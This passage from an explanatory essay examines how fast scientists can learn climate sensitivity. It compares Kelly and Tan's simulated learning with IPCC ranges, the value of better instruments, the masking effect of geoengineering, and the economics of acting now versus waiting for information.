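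The planner in Kelly and Tan's model can cut emissions faster than a real economy could. The cost of cutting emissions in a given year depends only on how deep that year's cuts are, so a sudden change adds no cost. In the 5 °C world, the planner goes from cutting emissions by 19% to cutting them by more than half in 17 years, without having to retire any power stations early. The model also leaves out tipping points, which Kelly and Tan say would make the planner more cautious and reduce the savings from learning.

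Whether a correction comes in time also depends on the temperature target. If the sensitivity is 5 °C and the planner knows this from the start, the best policy in Kelly and Tan's model lets greenhouse gases settle at 55% above their pre-industrial level. By the logarithmic rule, that means 3.2 °C of eventual warming. This much warming is optimal in the model because damages are mild, about 3% of output at 3.2 °C and 7% at 5 °C, and because the distant future is given little weight. Conte and Kelly point out that corrections are easier when the best temperature target rises with the sensitivity, since the planner then doesn't have to return to the original target. A government committed to 2 °C can't raise its target in this way. By 2018, carbon dioxide had already passed the level that would eventually cause 2 °C of warming if the sensitivity is 5 °C, so cutting emissions after discovering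 the high sensitivity would be too late unless concentrations also fell.

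## Has knowledge of climate sensitivity grown as the models predicted?

The planner in Kelly and Tan's simulations starts learning in 2005, so its progress can now be compared with about two decades of real history. By 2015 the planner's 95% interval for climate sensitivity is only about 1 °C wide. Climate scientists were far more uncertain than that in 2015, and the range they had published in 2013 was wider than the one from 2007.

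### Four decades of nearly the same range

The 1979 report, named after the meteorologist Jule Charney, took its range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C from two climate models, one of which gave 2 °C and the other 4 °C. According to *Climate sensitivity* (Gavin 2006), Charney averaged them to get 3 °C and widened the range by half a degree at each end to allow for error. The IPCC kept the range until its 2001 report.

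In 2007 the IPCC raised the lower end of its range to 2 °C, but in 2013 it returned to 1.5 °C because estimates from the temperature record had come out low. An influential one, by Alexander Otto and colleagues, gave 2.0 °C with a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 3.9 °C. Other kinds of evidence suggested higher values, and the 2013 report gave no best estimate.

In the IPCC's vocabulary, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

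| Assessment | Likely range | Width | Very likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | 1.5–4.5 °C (a judgement, not a calculated probability) | 3.0 °C | – |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5 °C | 2.5 °C | – |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5 °C | 3.0 °C | – |
| Sherwood and colleagues, 2020 | 2.6–4.1 °C | 1.5 °C | 2.3–4.7 °C |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4 °C | 1.5 °C | 2–5 °C |

Scientists may have learned something even though the range didn't change. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler told Hausfather that Charney's range was "way, way too small" for what people knew in 1979. On this view, scientists spent much of the next forty years finding out how uncertain they should have been in 1979. That is plausible, since two models are little evidence to base a range on. But it is hard to test, because nobody at the time worked out what a properly cautious range would have been.

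### What narrowed the range in 2020 and 2021

Sherwood and colleagues carried out the World Climate Research Programme's 2020 assessment, which combined evidence from the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since industrialisation, and past climates. In an account that Skeptical Science republished, they explain that they first worked out which limits on the sensitivity each line of evidence could and could not set. Leaving out any one of the three lines widened the likely range only to 2.3–4.5 °C.

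Marvel and Webb (2025), who both worked on the 2020 assessment, give enough of the numbers in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* to show why combining evidence narrows the range so much. The physics of feedbacks gives a λ, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming, of 1.30 watts per square metre with a standard deviation of 0.44. With 4.0 watts of forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, the 5–95% range for the sensitivity is 2.0 to 6.9 °C. The last ice age, using the 2020 assessment's figures for its cooling and forcing, gives 1.2 to 3.7 °C. Each range is about as wide as Charney's or wider. Multiplying the two likelihoods, as Bayes' rule requires for independent evidence, gives roughly 1.9 to 3.9 °C, because the feedback physics excludes the low values and the ice age the high ones.

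This two-line version gives a lower estimate than the published result, partly because it assumes that feedbacks were as strong in the ice age as in a warmer climate. The 2020 assessment's central assumption was that feedbacks amplify warming somewhat more in a warmer climate. That assumption alone raises the central estimate based on the ice age from 2.4 to 2.8 °C.

The temperature record mostly helped constrain the lower limit of sensitivity. Assuming feedbacks keep their historical strength, Forster and colleagues calculate a sensitivity of 2.5 °C from the energy budget, with a range of 1.6 to 4.8 °C. They then allow for the pattern effect by lowering λ by 0.5 watts, give or take 0.5, which changes the range to 1.7 to 13.8 °C. The lower limit hardly moves because low sensitivity corresponds to a large λ, and half a watt is a small part of it. At a sensitivity of 4.8 °C, λ is only 0.8 watts,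 so subtracting 0.5 removes more than half of it and raises the upper limit sharply. A smaller adjustment, based on climate models, gives an upper limit of 5.9 °C.

Only one of the IPCC's four lines of evidence, "emergent constraints", supported an upper limit of 5 °C by itself. Emergent constraints are statistical relations between climate models' sensitivities and observed changes. Combining the other three lines also gave a limit near 5 °C, but the IPCC had only medium confidence in that limit. The 2021 likely range is not fully independent of the very likely range, because the direct evidence for its ends was incomplete and the IPCC set them about halfway between the best estimate of 3 °C and the ends of the very likely range.

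The IPCC has not issued a new range since, and newer studies have not settled the matter. Marvel and Webb still describe the range as large. In a 2023 abstract reproduced in the online notes *Climate Sensitivity*, James Hansen and colleagues argued for 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, based on revised ice-age temperatures. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity*, get an estimate centred on 3.00 °C from fluctuations in global temperature. This agrees with the IPCC's best estimate but gives it only limited support, because their method has to correct for a relationship that is weaker in the newest climate models. The IPCC also declined to use estimates of this type directly in 2021, partly because modest changes in method could move the median from 2.5 to 3.5 °C.

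### The prediction and the outcome

Kelly and Tan's planner starts with about the same beliefs as the scientists of the time. Its prior puts two-thirds of the probability between 2.0 and 4.3 °C, close to the IPCC's likely range from 2007. It also puts 5% above 7.1 °C, while Weitzman's average over 22 published studies put 5% above 7 °C. So any later difference between the planner's beliefs and the scientists' has to come from the speed of learning.

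| Year | Simulated 95% interval | Simulated probability of 4.26 °C or more | Nearest IPCC assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.97–7.09 °C | 16.5% | 2007: likely 2–4.5 °C |
| 2015 | 2.39–3.30 °C | 0.02% | 2013: likely 1.5–4.5 °C |
| 2020 | 2.51–3.19 °C | under 0.0001% | 2021: likely 2.5–4 °C, very likely 2–5 °C |

(The 2005 interval seems to run from the lowest sensitivity the model allows up to the 95th percentile. An interval that left out 2.5% at each end would be 1.6 to 10.2 °C, which makes the simulated learning even faster.)

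By 2020 the simulated interval is 0.7 °C wide. The IPCC's very likely range is 3 °C wide, although it is only a 90% interval. Under the one-line model's update rule, a single year of data gives a 90% interval of 1.9 to 5.1 °C if the weather leaves the central estimate unchanged. The simulated planner would therefore have reached a range like the IPCC's 2021 range in 2006.

The comparison is worse for ruling out high sensitivities, which was the hopeful part of Kelly and Tan's result. The 2021 ranges imply roughly a 5–17% chance that the sensitivity is above 4.26 °C. The simulated planner started at 16.5%, so scientists have reduced this probability by a factor of at most about three, while the planner reduced it by a factor of more than 100,000.

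These simulated figures assume a true sensitivity of 2.76 °C. The planner would take longer to learn a higher value, but even at 5 °C the learning would have taken 16 years and finished in 2021.

### Why the real record was less informative

The energy budget calculation has sources of uncertainty that the simulated planner did not face. Forster and colleagues got their 2.5 °C from the same formula as the rough calculation for 2019, but compared 1850–1900 with 2006–2019. Their central values are 1.03 °C of warming, 2.20 watts per square metre of added forcing, and 0.59 watts per square metre of additional heat uptake. The next table varies one quantity at a time across its assessed range and keeps the others at their central values.

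| Quantity varied | Assessed range | Resulting sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Warming, including internal variability | 0.83–1.23 °C | 2.0–3.0 °C |
| Heat uptake | 0.24–0.94 watts | 2.1–3.2 °C |
| Forcing, uncertain mainly because of aerosols | 1.53–2.91 watts | 4.3–1.7 °C |
| Later weakening of λ as the pattern of warming shifts | 0–1.0 watts | 2.5–7.0 °C |

Weather noise, which appears only in the first row, is the only thing that keeps Kelly and Tan's planner from knowing the sensitivity. If that were also true in reality, the record would already give a range about 1 °C wide, much as they predicted for 2015. The uncertainties in the other rows do not shrink just because the record gets longer.

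Of the quantities in the table, knowledge of heat uptake has improved most. Since about 2006 a network of drifting floats called Argo has measured temperatures across nearly the whole ocean. Forster and colleagues say that, as a result, the main remaining trade-off in simple models fitted to the record is between sensitivity and aerosols.

The last row can mislead badly. In one full climate model, GFDL-CM4.0, the energy-budget method gives 1.8 °C when applied to a simulated historical period, but the model's real sensitivity is 5.0 °C. Even perfect measurements of everything in the budget could therefore lead to a confident but wrong estimate.

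Some researchers did learn about as fast as the simulated planner, by their own estimates. Johansson and colleagues fitted a simple climate model to temperature and ocean data up to 2011 and published a range of 2.0 to 3.2 °C in 2015. Skeie and colleagues used a similar model with data up to 2014 and got a range of 1.2 to 3.1 °C, with a central estimate of 1.9 °C, which is below the first group's range. The two groups chose different datasets, priors, forcing uncertainties and descriptions of internal variability. So a narrow posterior was available by 2015, but it depended on which group's assumptions one accepted.

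A model with one planner, one equation and one prior cannot represent this kind of disagreement. Marvel and Webb divide it into three parts: what the evidence is, which model should interpret it, and what people believed beforehand. Their example of disagreement about evidence is how much the planet cooled in the last ice age. The 2020 assessment put the cooling at 5 °C, with a 95% range of 3 to 7 °C, whereas a study by Tierney and colleagues from the same year put it at 6.1 °C, give or take 0.4 °C. With each study's own forcing, the first estimate gives a sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 °C and the second gives 2.6 to 4.7 °C. Marvel and Webb suspect that the second cooling estimate is too cold and too confident, but they treat both as reasonable for the sake of the example. An assessment that has to represent many experts will usually give a wider range than most of those experts would give individually.

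### Artificially fast learning

Before the 2021 assessment, some economists had already noticed that learning was fast in economic models while the real range had hardly changed in decades. *Calibrating Informational Dynamics*, a paper presented in January 2018 at a conference session of the Association of Environmental and Resource Economists, attributes this "artificially fast learning" to the distributions that modellers assume to keep the computations manageable. The paper reports that, with more general distributions, the model reproduces scientists' current estimates and the way their beliefs developed, and predicts that future learning will be several times slower than earlier work suggested. If "several" meant four and the correction applied to Kelly and Tan's averages, tail rejection would take about 58 years and full learning about 340.

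The paper is probably an earlier version of *General Bayesian Learning in Dynamic Stochastic Models*, by Rudik, Lemoine and Rosenthal (2018), which has the same subject, method and year. They calibrate beliefs to the actual history of the science and find that "nonconjugate" priors are critical for reproducing it. A conjugate prior keeps its shape when Bayes' rule updates it, as the bell curve for b₁ does in Kelly and Tan's model. This is convenient, but in that model it also means a year that contradicts the forecast narrows the belief about b₁ exactly as much as a year that fits it.

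Rudik and colleagues conclude that today's policymakers should not expect new information to arrive in time to revise their emissions policy. The 2018 version of the paper was clearly unfinished, since its abstract has "$XX" where the value of faster learning should be, but its criticism of conjugate priors is sound. A model in which uncertainty shrinks on schedule whatever scientists observe cannot represent what happened between 2007 and 2013, when the estimated range for climate sensitivity widened from 2.5 °C to 3 °C.

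### How learning can widen the range

Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013), in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, explain when uncertainty should widen. They distinguish negative learning, Oppenheimer and colleagues' term for beliefs moving away from the truth, from disconcerting learning, in which beliefs become more spread out, possibly while moving closer to the truth. Disconcerting learning typically happens when evidence is surprising but inconclusive.

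Suppose an observer thinks climate sensitivity is probably around 3 °C but gives a 10% chance to a rival theory that puts it around 5 °C. Under either theory, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Results then start to arrive, each four times as probable under the rival theory as under the first.

| Surprising results so far | Probability of the 5 °C theory | Overall standard deviation |
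|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.78 °C |
| 1 | 31% | 1.05 °C |
| 2 | 64% | 1.08 °C |
| 3 | 88% | 0.83 °C |
| 4 | 97% | 0.62 °C |

If the rival theory is true, each of these results improves the observer's beliefs. But the uncertainty rises at first, is still above its starting point after three results, and only then falls below it. An outsider who judged progress by the width of the range would think the research was failing.

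Hannart and colleagues show that the range is more likely to widen when the distribution is lopsided or has a heavy tail, as the one for climate sensitivity does. It is then very hard to predict how the uncertainty will change. They advise against using the width of the range to monitor progress in climate science, in conclusions that Curry (2013) quotes at length in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*.

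The IPCC's 2013 report fits the description quite well. Low estimates from the temperature record were surprising but too weak to outweigh the other evidence, and the range widened. If the present best estimate of 3 °C is right, Otto and colleagues' estimate of 2.0 °C was also a step away from the truth, so there may have been some negative learning. The range narrowed once researchers could explain most of the discrepancy.

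Widening makes the models' prediction harder to test, because a defender can attribute any delay to a temporary widening before the range narrows. This defence doesn't work for Kelly and Tan's model, because their average simulated interval for climate sensitivity shrinks at every date they report.

### The evidence the models leave out

A defender of faster learning could point out that models of this kind leave out the sort of research that lowered the upper limit on climate sensitivity in 2020 and 2021. With the pattern effect included, the temperature record alone gave an upper limit somewhere between 5.9 and 13.8 °C. Adding the other evidence lowered it to 5 °C, and Marvel and Webb say that past climates provided the strongest constraints in the 2020 assessment.

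Research also changed the estimates drawn from the temperature record. Forster and colleagues list four reasons why their energy-budget estimates are higher than those of 2013: revised warming trends, an 8% larger forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, stronger estimated cooling by aerosols, and the allowance for the pattern effect. Extra years of data contributed, but most of the change came from reanalysing years that had already passed.

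This reply doesn't justify the predicted speed, though, because real scientists had all the simulated planner's evidence and more, yet learned far less. If the other research contributed a lot, the temperature record must have contributed even less than the comparison suggests. Leaving out that research matters more for pessimistic forecasts. A model in which people learn only from new readings of carbon dioxide and temperature could not have predicted that the likely range would halve within three years of the 2018 paper.

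Research doesn't always narrow the range either. The previous generation of climate models had sensitivities from 2.1 to 4.7 °C. In the latest generation, according to Hausfather, about 35% of the models were above 4.5 °C and 18% were above 5 °C. If the IPCC had based its 2021 range on the models' spread, as it partly did in earlier reports, the range might well have widened. But several of the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and researchers have since given such models less weight. Bauer and colleagues say that the temperature record indirectly limits high sensitivities in this way, but that it usually removes only the extreme tail.

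## Can research and better measurement shorten the wait?

In most learning-time models, the observer gets one temperature reading a year, always equally noisy, and can only wait for the next one. Hwang and colleagues let their planner choose both how far to cut emissions and how much to spend on the weather stations, ships and buoys that measure global temperature.

### What spending buys

Spending affects only part of the noise. In the model, the measurement error shrinks in proportion to the money invested in instruments, while natural variability stays the same:

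noise variance = 0.0064 + 0.0036 × (950 / K)

K is the total investment so far, in millions of dollars. It starts at 950 because Hwang and colleagues estimate that the instruments in use in 2005 cost about $500 million to install and about $450 million a year to run. The 0.0064 is the variance from natural variability, which has a standard deviation of 0.08 °C and does not change with spending.

Putting these variances into Kelly and Tan's one-line equation shows how quickly the returns diminish. Each wait is the time to full learning at a constant 1 °C of warming, as in the earlier hand calculation.

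| Total invested in instruments | Measurement error | Total noise | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.95 billion | 0.06 °C | 0.10 °C | 97 years |
| $9.5 billion | 0.02 °C | 0.08 °C | 65 years |
| $342 billion | 0.003 °C | 0.08 °C | 62 years |

The first $8.6 billion of new money saves about 30 years, and the next $330 billion saves about three.

The gain in Hwang and colleagues' own simulations is smaller. Investment cuts the time needed to halve the coefficient of variation of the sensitivity from 51 years to 45. One reason is that warming makes later years more informative, so needing a third less evidence shortens the wait by less than a third. The effect on the tail is larger. If the true sensitivity is 3 °C, the planner in 2055 gives values above 6 °C a probability of 3.2% with investment and 5.3% without. By 2105 the probabilities are 0.1% with investment and 0.6% without.

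The planner spends about $340 billion in the first year and very little afterwards, since early knowledge is useful for longer. Hwang and colleagues take this as evidence that the world spends far too little on observation. It is plausible that the world spends too little, but the $340 billion figure mostly reflects a stopping rule. They assume that the planner stops investing once the measurement variance falls below 0.00001, which caps first-year spending at $341 billion. Loosening that limit tenfold lowers spending to $34 billion, and tightening it tenfold raises spending to $3.4 trillion. The planner spends this much partly because the model has a fat tail and no ceiling on temperature, so there is always some chance of an extreme catastrophe to learn about.

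In Kelly and Tan's model, faster learning also lowers the best carbon tax because it reduces the need for insurance. The table shows the 2015 tax in dollars per ton of carbon, first with ordinary climate damages and then with the damages Weitzman proposed, which rise steeply at high temperatures.

| Planner | Ordinary damages | Steep damages |
|---|---|---|
| Certain that the sensitivity is 3 °C | $32.0 | $37.7 |
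| Uncertain, never learns | $39.0 | $201.2 |
| Learns from existing instruments | $37.6 | $56.4 |
| Also invests in better instruments | $35.8 | $43.2 |

The uncertain planners also start with a higher best guess, about 3.4 °C, so insurance explains only part of the difference from the first row. With steep damages, most of the reduction comes from learning at all. Better instruments then take off another 23%, compared with 5% under ordinary damages.

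These results assume that one planner decides for the whole world. Hwang and colleagues point out that uncertainty can help countries cooperate. If so, paying to reduce it might encourage some countries to leave emissions cuts to others.

### More accurate satellites

Random errors in thermometer readings average out if there are enough thermometers. Satellite errors are harder to remove because the sensors drift slowly in orbit, and this drift looks just like a trend in the climate. NASA scientists therefore proposed CLARREO, a mission with instruments accurate enough to serve as a reference for calibrating other satellites.

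*Climate change observation accuracy* (Wielicki, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) estimates that such instruments would measure the temperature trend to within about 0.1 °C per decade 15 years sooner than existing satellites, and would narrow the uncertainty about cloud feedback 15 to 20 years sooner. Ground stations and buoys already record temperature fairly precisely, so an observer who also uses those records would presumably save less time on the temperature trend.

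The calculation rests on a formula for the uncertainty of a trend measured over *n* years:

(trend uncertainty)² = (12 / *n*³) × (natural variability + calibration error + orbit error)

Each term in the second bracket is a variance multiplied by the number of years over which its fluctuations persist. The orbit error arises because a satellite measures only some places at some times of day. Doubling the length of the record cuts the trend uncertainty by a factor of 2.8, so a few extra years can offset a good deal of inaccuracy. If instrument errors contribute as much as natural variability, detecting a trend takes only 26% longer than with perfect instruments. Perfect instruments would halve the wait only if instrument errors contributed seven times as much as natural variability.

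*Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (Cooke, Golub and colleagues, 2016) estimates the value of learning this earlier. In its scenario, society emits as usual from 2020 until it is 95% sure that the planet is warming by more than 0.2 °C per decade. It then switches to whichever of three lower-emissions paths has the largest expected net benefit. With the better instruments, it would switch in 2040 if climate sensitivity was between 3.4 and 4.7 °C, whereas with existing satellites it would switch that year only if sensitivity was at least 8.5 °C. If sensitivity was below about 2 °C, neither system would trigger a switch in the period studied.

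Switching earlier is worth $9 trillion in today's terms if society discounts the future at 3% a year, $16.7 trillion at 2.5%, and $1.07 trillion at 5%. Wielicki and colleagues estimate that an advanced observing system would cost about $10 billion more a year worldwide and return $50 for every dollar spent. That return comes from an earlier estimate, which counted the climate damage avoided but not the cost of cutting emissions. With the later figures, the return is roughly $40 at a 3% discount rate and $7 at 5%.

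Those would still be remarkable investments, but the estimate depends heavily on what society does while it waits. In this scenario it does nothing until the alarm goes off, so each year saved means one less year of unrestricted emissions. Hwang and colleagues cite much lower values from other studies, including Nordhaus and Popp's estimate that learning the sensitivity at once rather than in fifty years was worth $7–12 billion. Governments have adopted some climate policies without waiting for this kind of proof, so the real benefit of a faster alarm is probably well below $9 trillion.

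Cooke and colleagues' result also depends on society choosing a good response. At a 5% discount rate, the strictest of the three paths costs more than it saves. If society is bound to choose that path, the better instruments are worth minus $1.2 trillion, because society would make the mistake sooner.

Their most doubtful assumption is that some new method would greatly reduce the uncertainty about aerosols by 2020, which had not happened by the time of the 2021 assessment. They needed this assumption because their model calculates sensitivity from the rate of warming with no error except noise, which is possible only if the forcing is known. More accurate satellites would detect the trend sooner, but scientists could still disagree about its cause.

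### What better instruments cannot remove

Even with perfect thermometers, the wait in the simplified calculation would be 62 years, because the weather would still vary. The slow ocean is a bigger obstacle. Climates C and D, with sensitivities of 3.0 and 3.8 °C, stay within about 0.04 °C of each other for seventy years. This difference is half the standard deviation of natural variability in a single year, so removing measurement error would barely help distinguish them.

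Measuring ocean heat content would help more, because it shows how much warming the ocean is delaying. Sea level provides a further check. Clouds, the most uncertain feedback, are another candidate. In *Monetizing the Value of Measurements of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2020) found that a system for measuring changes in the clouds' effect on the energy balance would be worth more than one for measuring the temperature trend. The pattern effect limits this approach too, because no instrument can observe how clouds will respond to a pattern of warming that has not happened yet.

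Research that does not depend on new temperature readings may be the most efficient way to shorten the wait. In Jensen and Traeger's model, the prior carries as much weight as about 70 years of readings. Halving its standard deviation quadruples its precision, which is equivalent to adding about 210 years of readings. Research of this kind did much to halve the width of the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity between 2013 and 2021. The comparison is loose because the IPCC's ranges are not the model's prior, but it suggests that research can replace a very long wait.

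### Keeping the record going

All these estimates assume that measurements will continue at their present quality or better. Gaps are especially harmful because if one satellite fails before its successor is running, scientists may be unable to distinguish a difference between the two instruments from a real change in the climate. In 2016 Wielicki and colleagues listed many kinds of satellite measurement that had no long-term commitment, including those of the Earth's energy balance and sea level, and said that surface and ocean observations had similar problems.

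On 17 November, NASA (2026) announced that Terra, one of the satellites that supply this record, would stop collecting science data after 27 years. NASA's *Terra Science Ends on December 1, 2026* lists CERES among the satellite's instruments. CERES measures the sunlight that the Earth reflects and the heat it radiates, and estimates of λ from satellite data depend on such measurements. Other satellites also carry CERES instruments, so the series need not end with Terra, but fewer instruments will remain for cross-checking.

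The US weather agency, NOAA, also plans a smaller next generation of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. *Trump Admin Cuts to Satellite Program Could Undermine Weather Forecasting* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that the administration cut the programme from six satellites to four and from five instruments to two. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found it unclear whether the new satellites would match the capabilities of the present ones. These are mainly weather satellites, so they affect estimates of climate sensitivity only indirectly. Still, the models assume that observations will stay as good as they are or improve, and both of these changes in the United States tend to make them worse.

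### When a safeguard hides the evidence

Measures that limit warming can also slow learning. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth with reflective sulphur particles, which would shrink the temperature change that the observer has to detect. Kelly and colleagues found that any planet-wide deployment of realistic size would slow learning about both climate sensitivity and how well the particles work.

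The particles weaken the signal and also make the temperature harder to interpret, because their effect is uncertain. A warm year could be due to strong feedback, weak cooling from the particles, or natural variation in the weather.

A very large dose of sulphur particles would be informative, because it would lower the temperature by more than weather could. But adding particles would speed up learning about how effective they are only above about 37 million tonnes of sulphur, far more than Mount Pinatubo released in 1991. For learning about feedback, and so about climate sensitivity, the threshold is about 570 million tonnes. The best policy in the model never reaches the lower threshold.

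The planner still uses some particles for cooling, especially in the first years, in case climate sensitivity is high. But their uncertain effectiveness and the slower learning make them less attractive, reducing peak use by about 41% compared with an earlier study that took their effectiveness as known. Kelly and colleagues do not model laboratory work or local field trials, which could provide information about the particles without hiding the global signal.

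If particles held the warming at 0.5 °C instead of 1 °C, each year would provide a quarter of the evidence. Full learning would then take 469 years instead of 117, by Kelly and Tan's equation, even if the observer knew exactly how much the particles cool the planet. Emissions cuts hardly slow learning in the short run, because carbon dioxide has built up over centuries. In Kelly and colleagues' model, halting all emissions for a year changes the variance of either unknown by less than 0.01%, so emitting more would also be a poor way to learn.

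A safeguard that works removes some of the evidence about the danger it guards against. When little harm occurs, it is hard to tell whether the danger was small or the protection was strong. Aerosol pollution has accidentally had this effect on the climate record by masking an uncertain part of the warming. Measuring a safeguard's strength separately recovers part of the lost evidence. Without that measurement, a mild outcome is weak grounds for removing the safeguard.

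## Does slow learning defeat the case for waiting?

Slow learning weakens the case for delaying emissions cuts but does not defeat it. Delay may allow better information to arrive, and it lets people spend the money on something else in the meantime. If nobody will know the climate sensitivity for decades, the first benefit is lost but the second remains. Someone who expects small damages and expensive cuts therefore has little reason to cut much today, however slowly the evidence comes in.

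An all-or-nothing decision shows where the learning time matters. Suppose that a programme costs $100 billion, which nobody can recover once it has started. If the sensitivity is high, launching now prevents $600 billion of damage, and each decade of delay lowers that by $60 billion. If the sensitivity is moderate, the programme prevents nothing. Suppose also that the probability of a high sensitivity is 20%, and ignore interest. The expected gains are then

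- launching now: 0.2 × 600 − 100 = $20 billion
- learning the truth after ten years, and launching only if the sensitivity is high: 0.2 × (540 − 100) = $88 billion

Waiting is better here because there is an 80% chance of saving the whole $100 billion. The value of waiting falls by $12 billion for each extra decade it takes to learn the answer, and drops to $20 billion after 67 years. This break-even time depends heavily on what people believe today.

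| Probability of a high sensitivity | Expected gain from launching now | Waiting is best if the answer arrives within |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$40 billion | 83 years |
| 20% | $20 billion | 67 years |
| 40% | $140 billion | 25 years |
| 80% | $380 billion | 4 years |

If learning takes fifty years, waiting is better at a probability of 20%, and launching now is better at 40%. At 10%, if learning takes more than 83 years, it is best never to launch, because the programme loses money on average and no useful information will arrive to change that.

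### When expected learning changes today's choice

Most climate policy is not all-or-nothing. Governments choose how far to cut now and can adjust later. Webster analysed this kind of choice with two periods, in a report of 2000 that became a journal article in 2002. He compared a planner who will know the damages exactly before making the second choice with one who will never learn anything more. The prospect of learning affects today's best policy only if today's choice changes later marginal costs or damages, meaning the cost or benefit of one more unit of cuts later on. If C₂ is the total cost in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ are the emissions in the two periods, learning makes no difference to x₁ whenever

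∂²C₂ / ∂x₁∂x₂ = 0

Today's emissions may still do a great deal of harm in the second period, and the planner counts that harm when choosing x₁, with or without learning. But if the harm is a fixed amount that does not alter the later choice, expecting to know more by then gives no reason to emit more or less now.

Suppose, for example, that there is an 80% chance that each unit of emissions cuts prevents $10 of damage and a 20% chance that each prevents $60, an average of $20. The first unit in each period costs about $1, the second about $2, and so on. The planner should keep cutting until the next unit costs as much as the average damage it prevents, so the best cut today is 20 units. In the second period, a planner who has learned nothing cuts 20 units again, while one who has learned which figure is right cuts either 10 or 60. Learning doubles the expected net gain in that period, from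 $200 to $400, but both planners cut 20 units today.

Today's cuts may restrict later ones. If industry can expand its cuts by at most 10 units from one period to the next, the planner who expects to learn should cut 25 units today. This allows 35 units later, when one more would bring a net gain of $60 − $35 = $25 in the bad case. A 20% chance of gaining $25 is worth $5, so the planner should pay $25 today for a unit that by itself prevents only $20 of damage. If instead today's cuts commit the economy to cutting at least as much later, the planner should cut only 15.6 units, since there is an 80% chance of regretting the commitment. A planner who never learns cuts 20 units in both periods, so neither restriction changes that plan.

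| Link between the periods | Best cut today without learning | Best cut today with learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| Later cuts can exceed today's by at most 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Later cuts cannot be smaller than today's | 20 | 15.6 |
| Both restrictions | 20 | 19 |
| Both, but later cuts can be up to 5 smaller | 20 | 21 |

Webster explains the direction by comparing two regrets. In what he calls the precautionary case, the planner mainly fears having cut emissions too little if damages turn out to be high. In the sunk-cost case, the main fear is having paid for cuts that prove unnecessary.

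Slower learning moves the best cut back towards 20 units, the best cut without learning. If costs are sunk, that means cutting more today, as people who say "learning is slow, so act now" would expect. But if the main difficulty is expanding the cuts quickly, it means cutting *less* today than if learning were fast, because there is less point in preparing to respond to news that will not come. In this example, beliefs about damages matter more than either effect. Raising the probability of the $60 damages from 20% to 40% raises the best cut without learning from 20 units to 30.

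Webster also tried the comparison with a simplified version of MIT's model of the economy and climate. In the model, industrialised countries set one limit on their emissions growth for 2010–2019 and another for 2020–2100. Climate sensitivity, ocean uptake and the size of the damages were all uncertain. Learning strongly affected the later limit, which was looser than without learning in 80% of cases and tighter in 14%. It had no effect on the first limit until Webster assumed an 85% probability of high sensitivity, an 85% probability of slow ocean uptake and at least a 95% probability of high damages.

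This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best policy for the first decade was already to do nothing, so the model could not have shown a small push towards looser limits. Webster attributed the result to the lack of links between periods. When he added one, by letting early cuts make later cuts cheaper through better technology, learning did matter. With learning, the best limits today were stricter if the expected damages were moderate and looser if they were high. He concluded that the argument over acting now or waiting is about the expected size of the costs and damages, and has little to do with beliefs about learning.

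### Two kinds of commitment

Economists had been arguing over such links for some years. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, described two that conflict. Greenhouse gases stay in the air for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until more is known, but money spent on equipment for cutting emissions is hard to recover, which is a reason to delay some of that investment. In another article that year, *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation*, he suggested that a temporary carbon tax might be better than a permanent one because it could keep more options open.

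Kolstad's numerical results favoured waiting. According to the summary in Narain and Fisher's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming* (1998), irreversible investment lowered spending on emissions cuts, but irreversible emissions did not raise it. This is because the permanence of emissions restricts a planner only if the news is so bad that the planner would want to go beyond zero emissions and remove carbon from the air. Damages in Kolstad's model were never that severe. Unneeded equipment, however, wastes money even if the news is only slightly better than expected.

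Narain and Fisher argued that this result came partly from how earlier studies defined irreversibility, and partly from their assumption that nobody could influence the risk of catastrophe. In their own model, the probability of a catastrophe rises with the stock of greenhouse gases, and this gives a stronger reason to cut emissions early than sunk investment gives to wait. They assume that a catastrophe destroys all welfare for ever, which makes avoiding it very valuable. But it is reasonable to think that emissions affect the risk, and a model without that link leaves out one of the main reasons for cutting early.

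### How much learning changes the carbon tax

Later studies used larger models to examine similar questions. Jensen and Traeger used a version of DICE, Nordhaus's integrated assessment model, as did Lemoine and Rudik (2017), and both studies made climate sensitivity uncertain. The table gives the best initial carbon tax in dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| | Jensen and Traeger, tax in 2014 | Lemoine and Rudik, tax in 2005 |
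|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity known | $10.90 | $7.80 |
| Sensitivity uncertain, with slow learning or none | $13.50 (slow) | $7.87 (none) |
| Sensitivity uncertain, with learning | $13.20 | $8.52 |

In Jensen and Traeger's model, uncertainty raises the tax by more than a fifth, and the speed of learning changes it by only about 2%. They conclude that expecting to learn is no reason to wait. But they did not test a planner who learns quickly. Even in their faster case, the prior weighs as much as 70 years of temperature readings, and in the slower case about 330 years. They show that the tax is nearly the same whether learning is slow or very slow, but a planner who expected an answer within ten years might reasonably choose a different tax.

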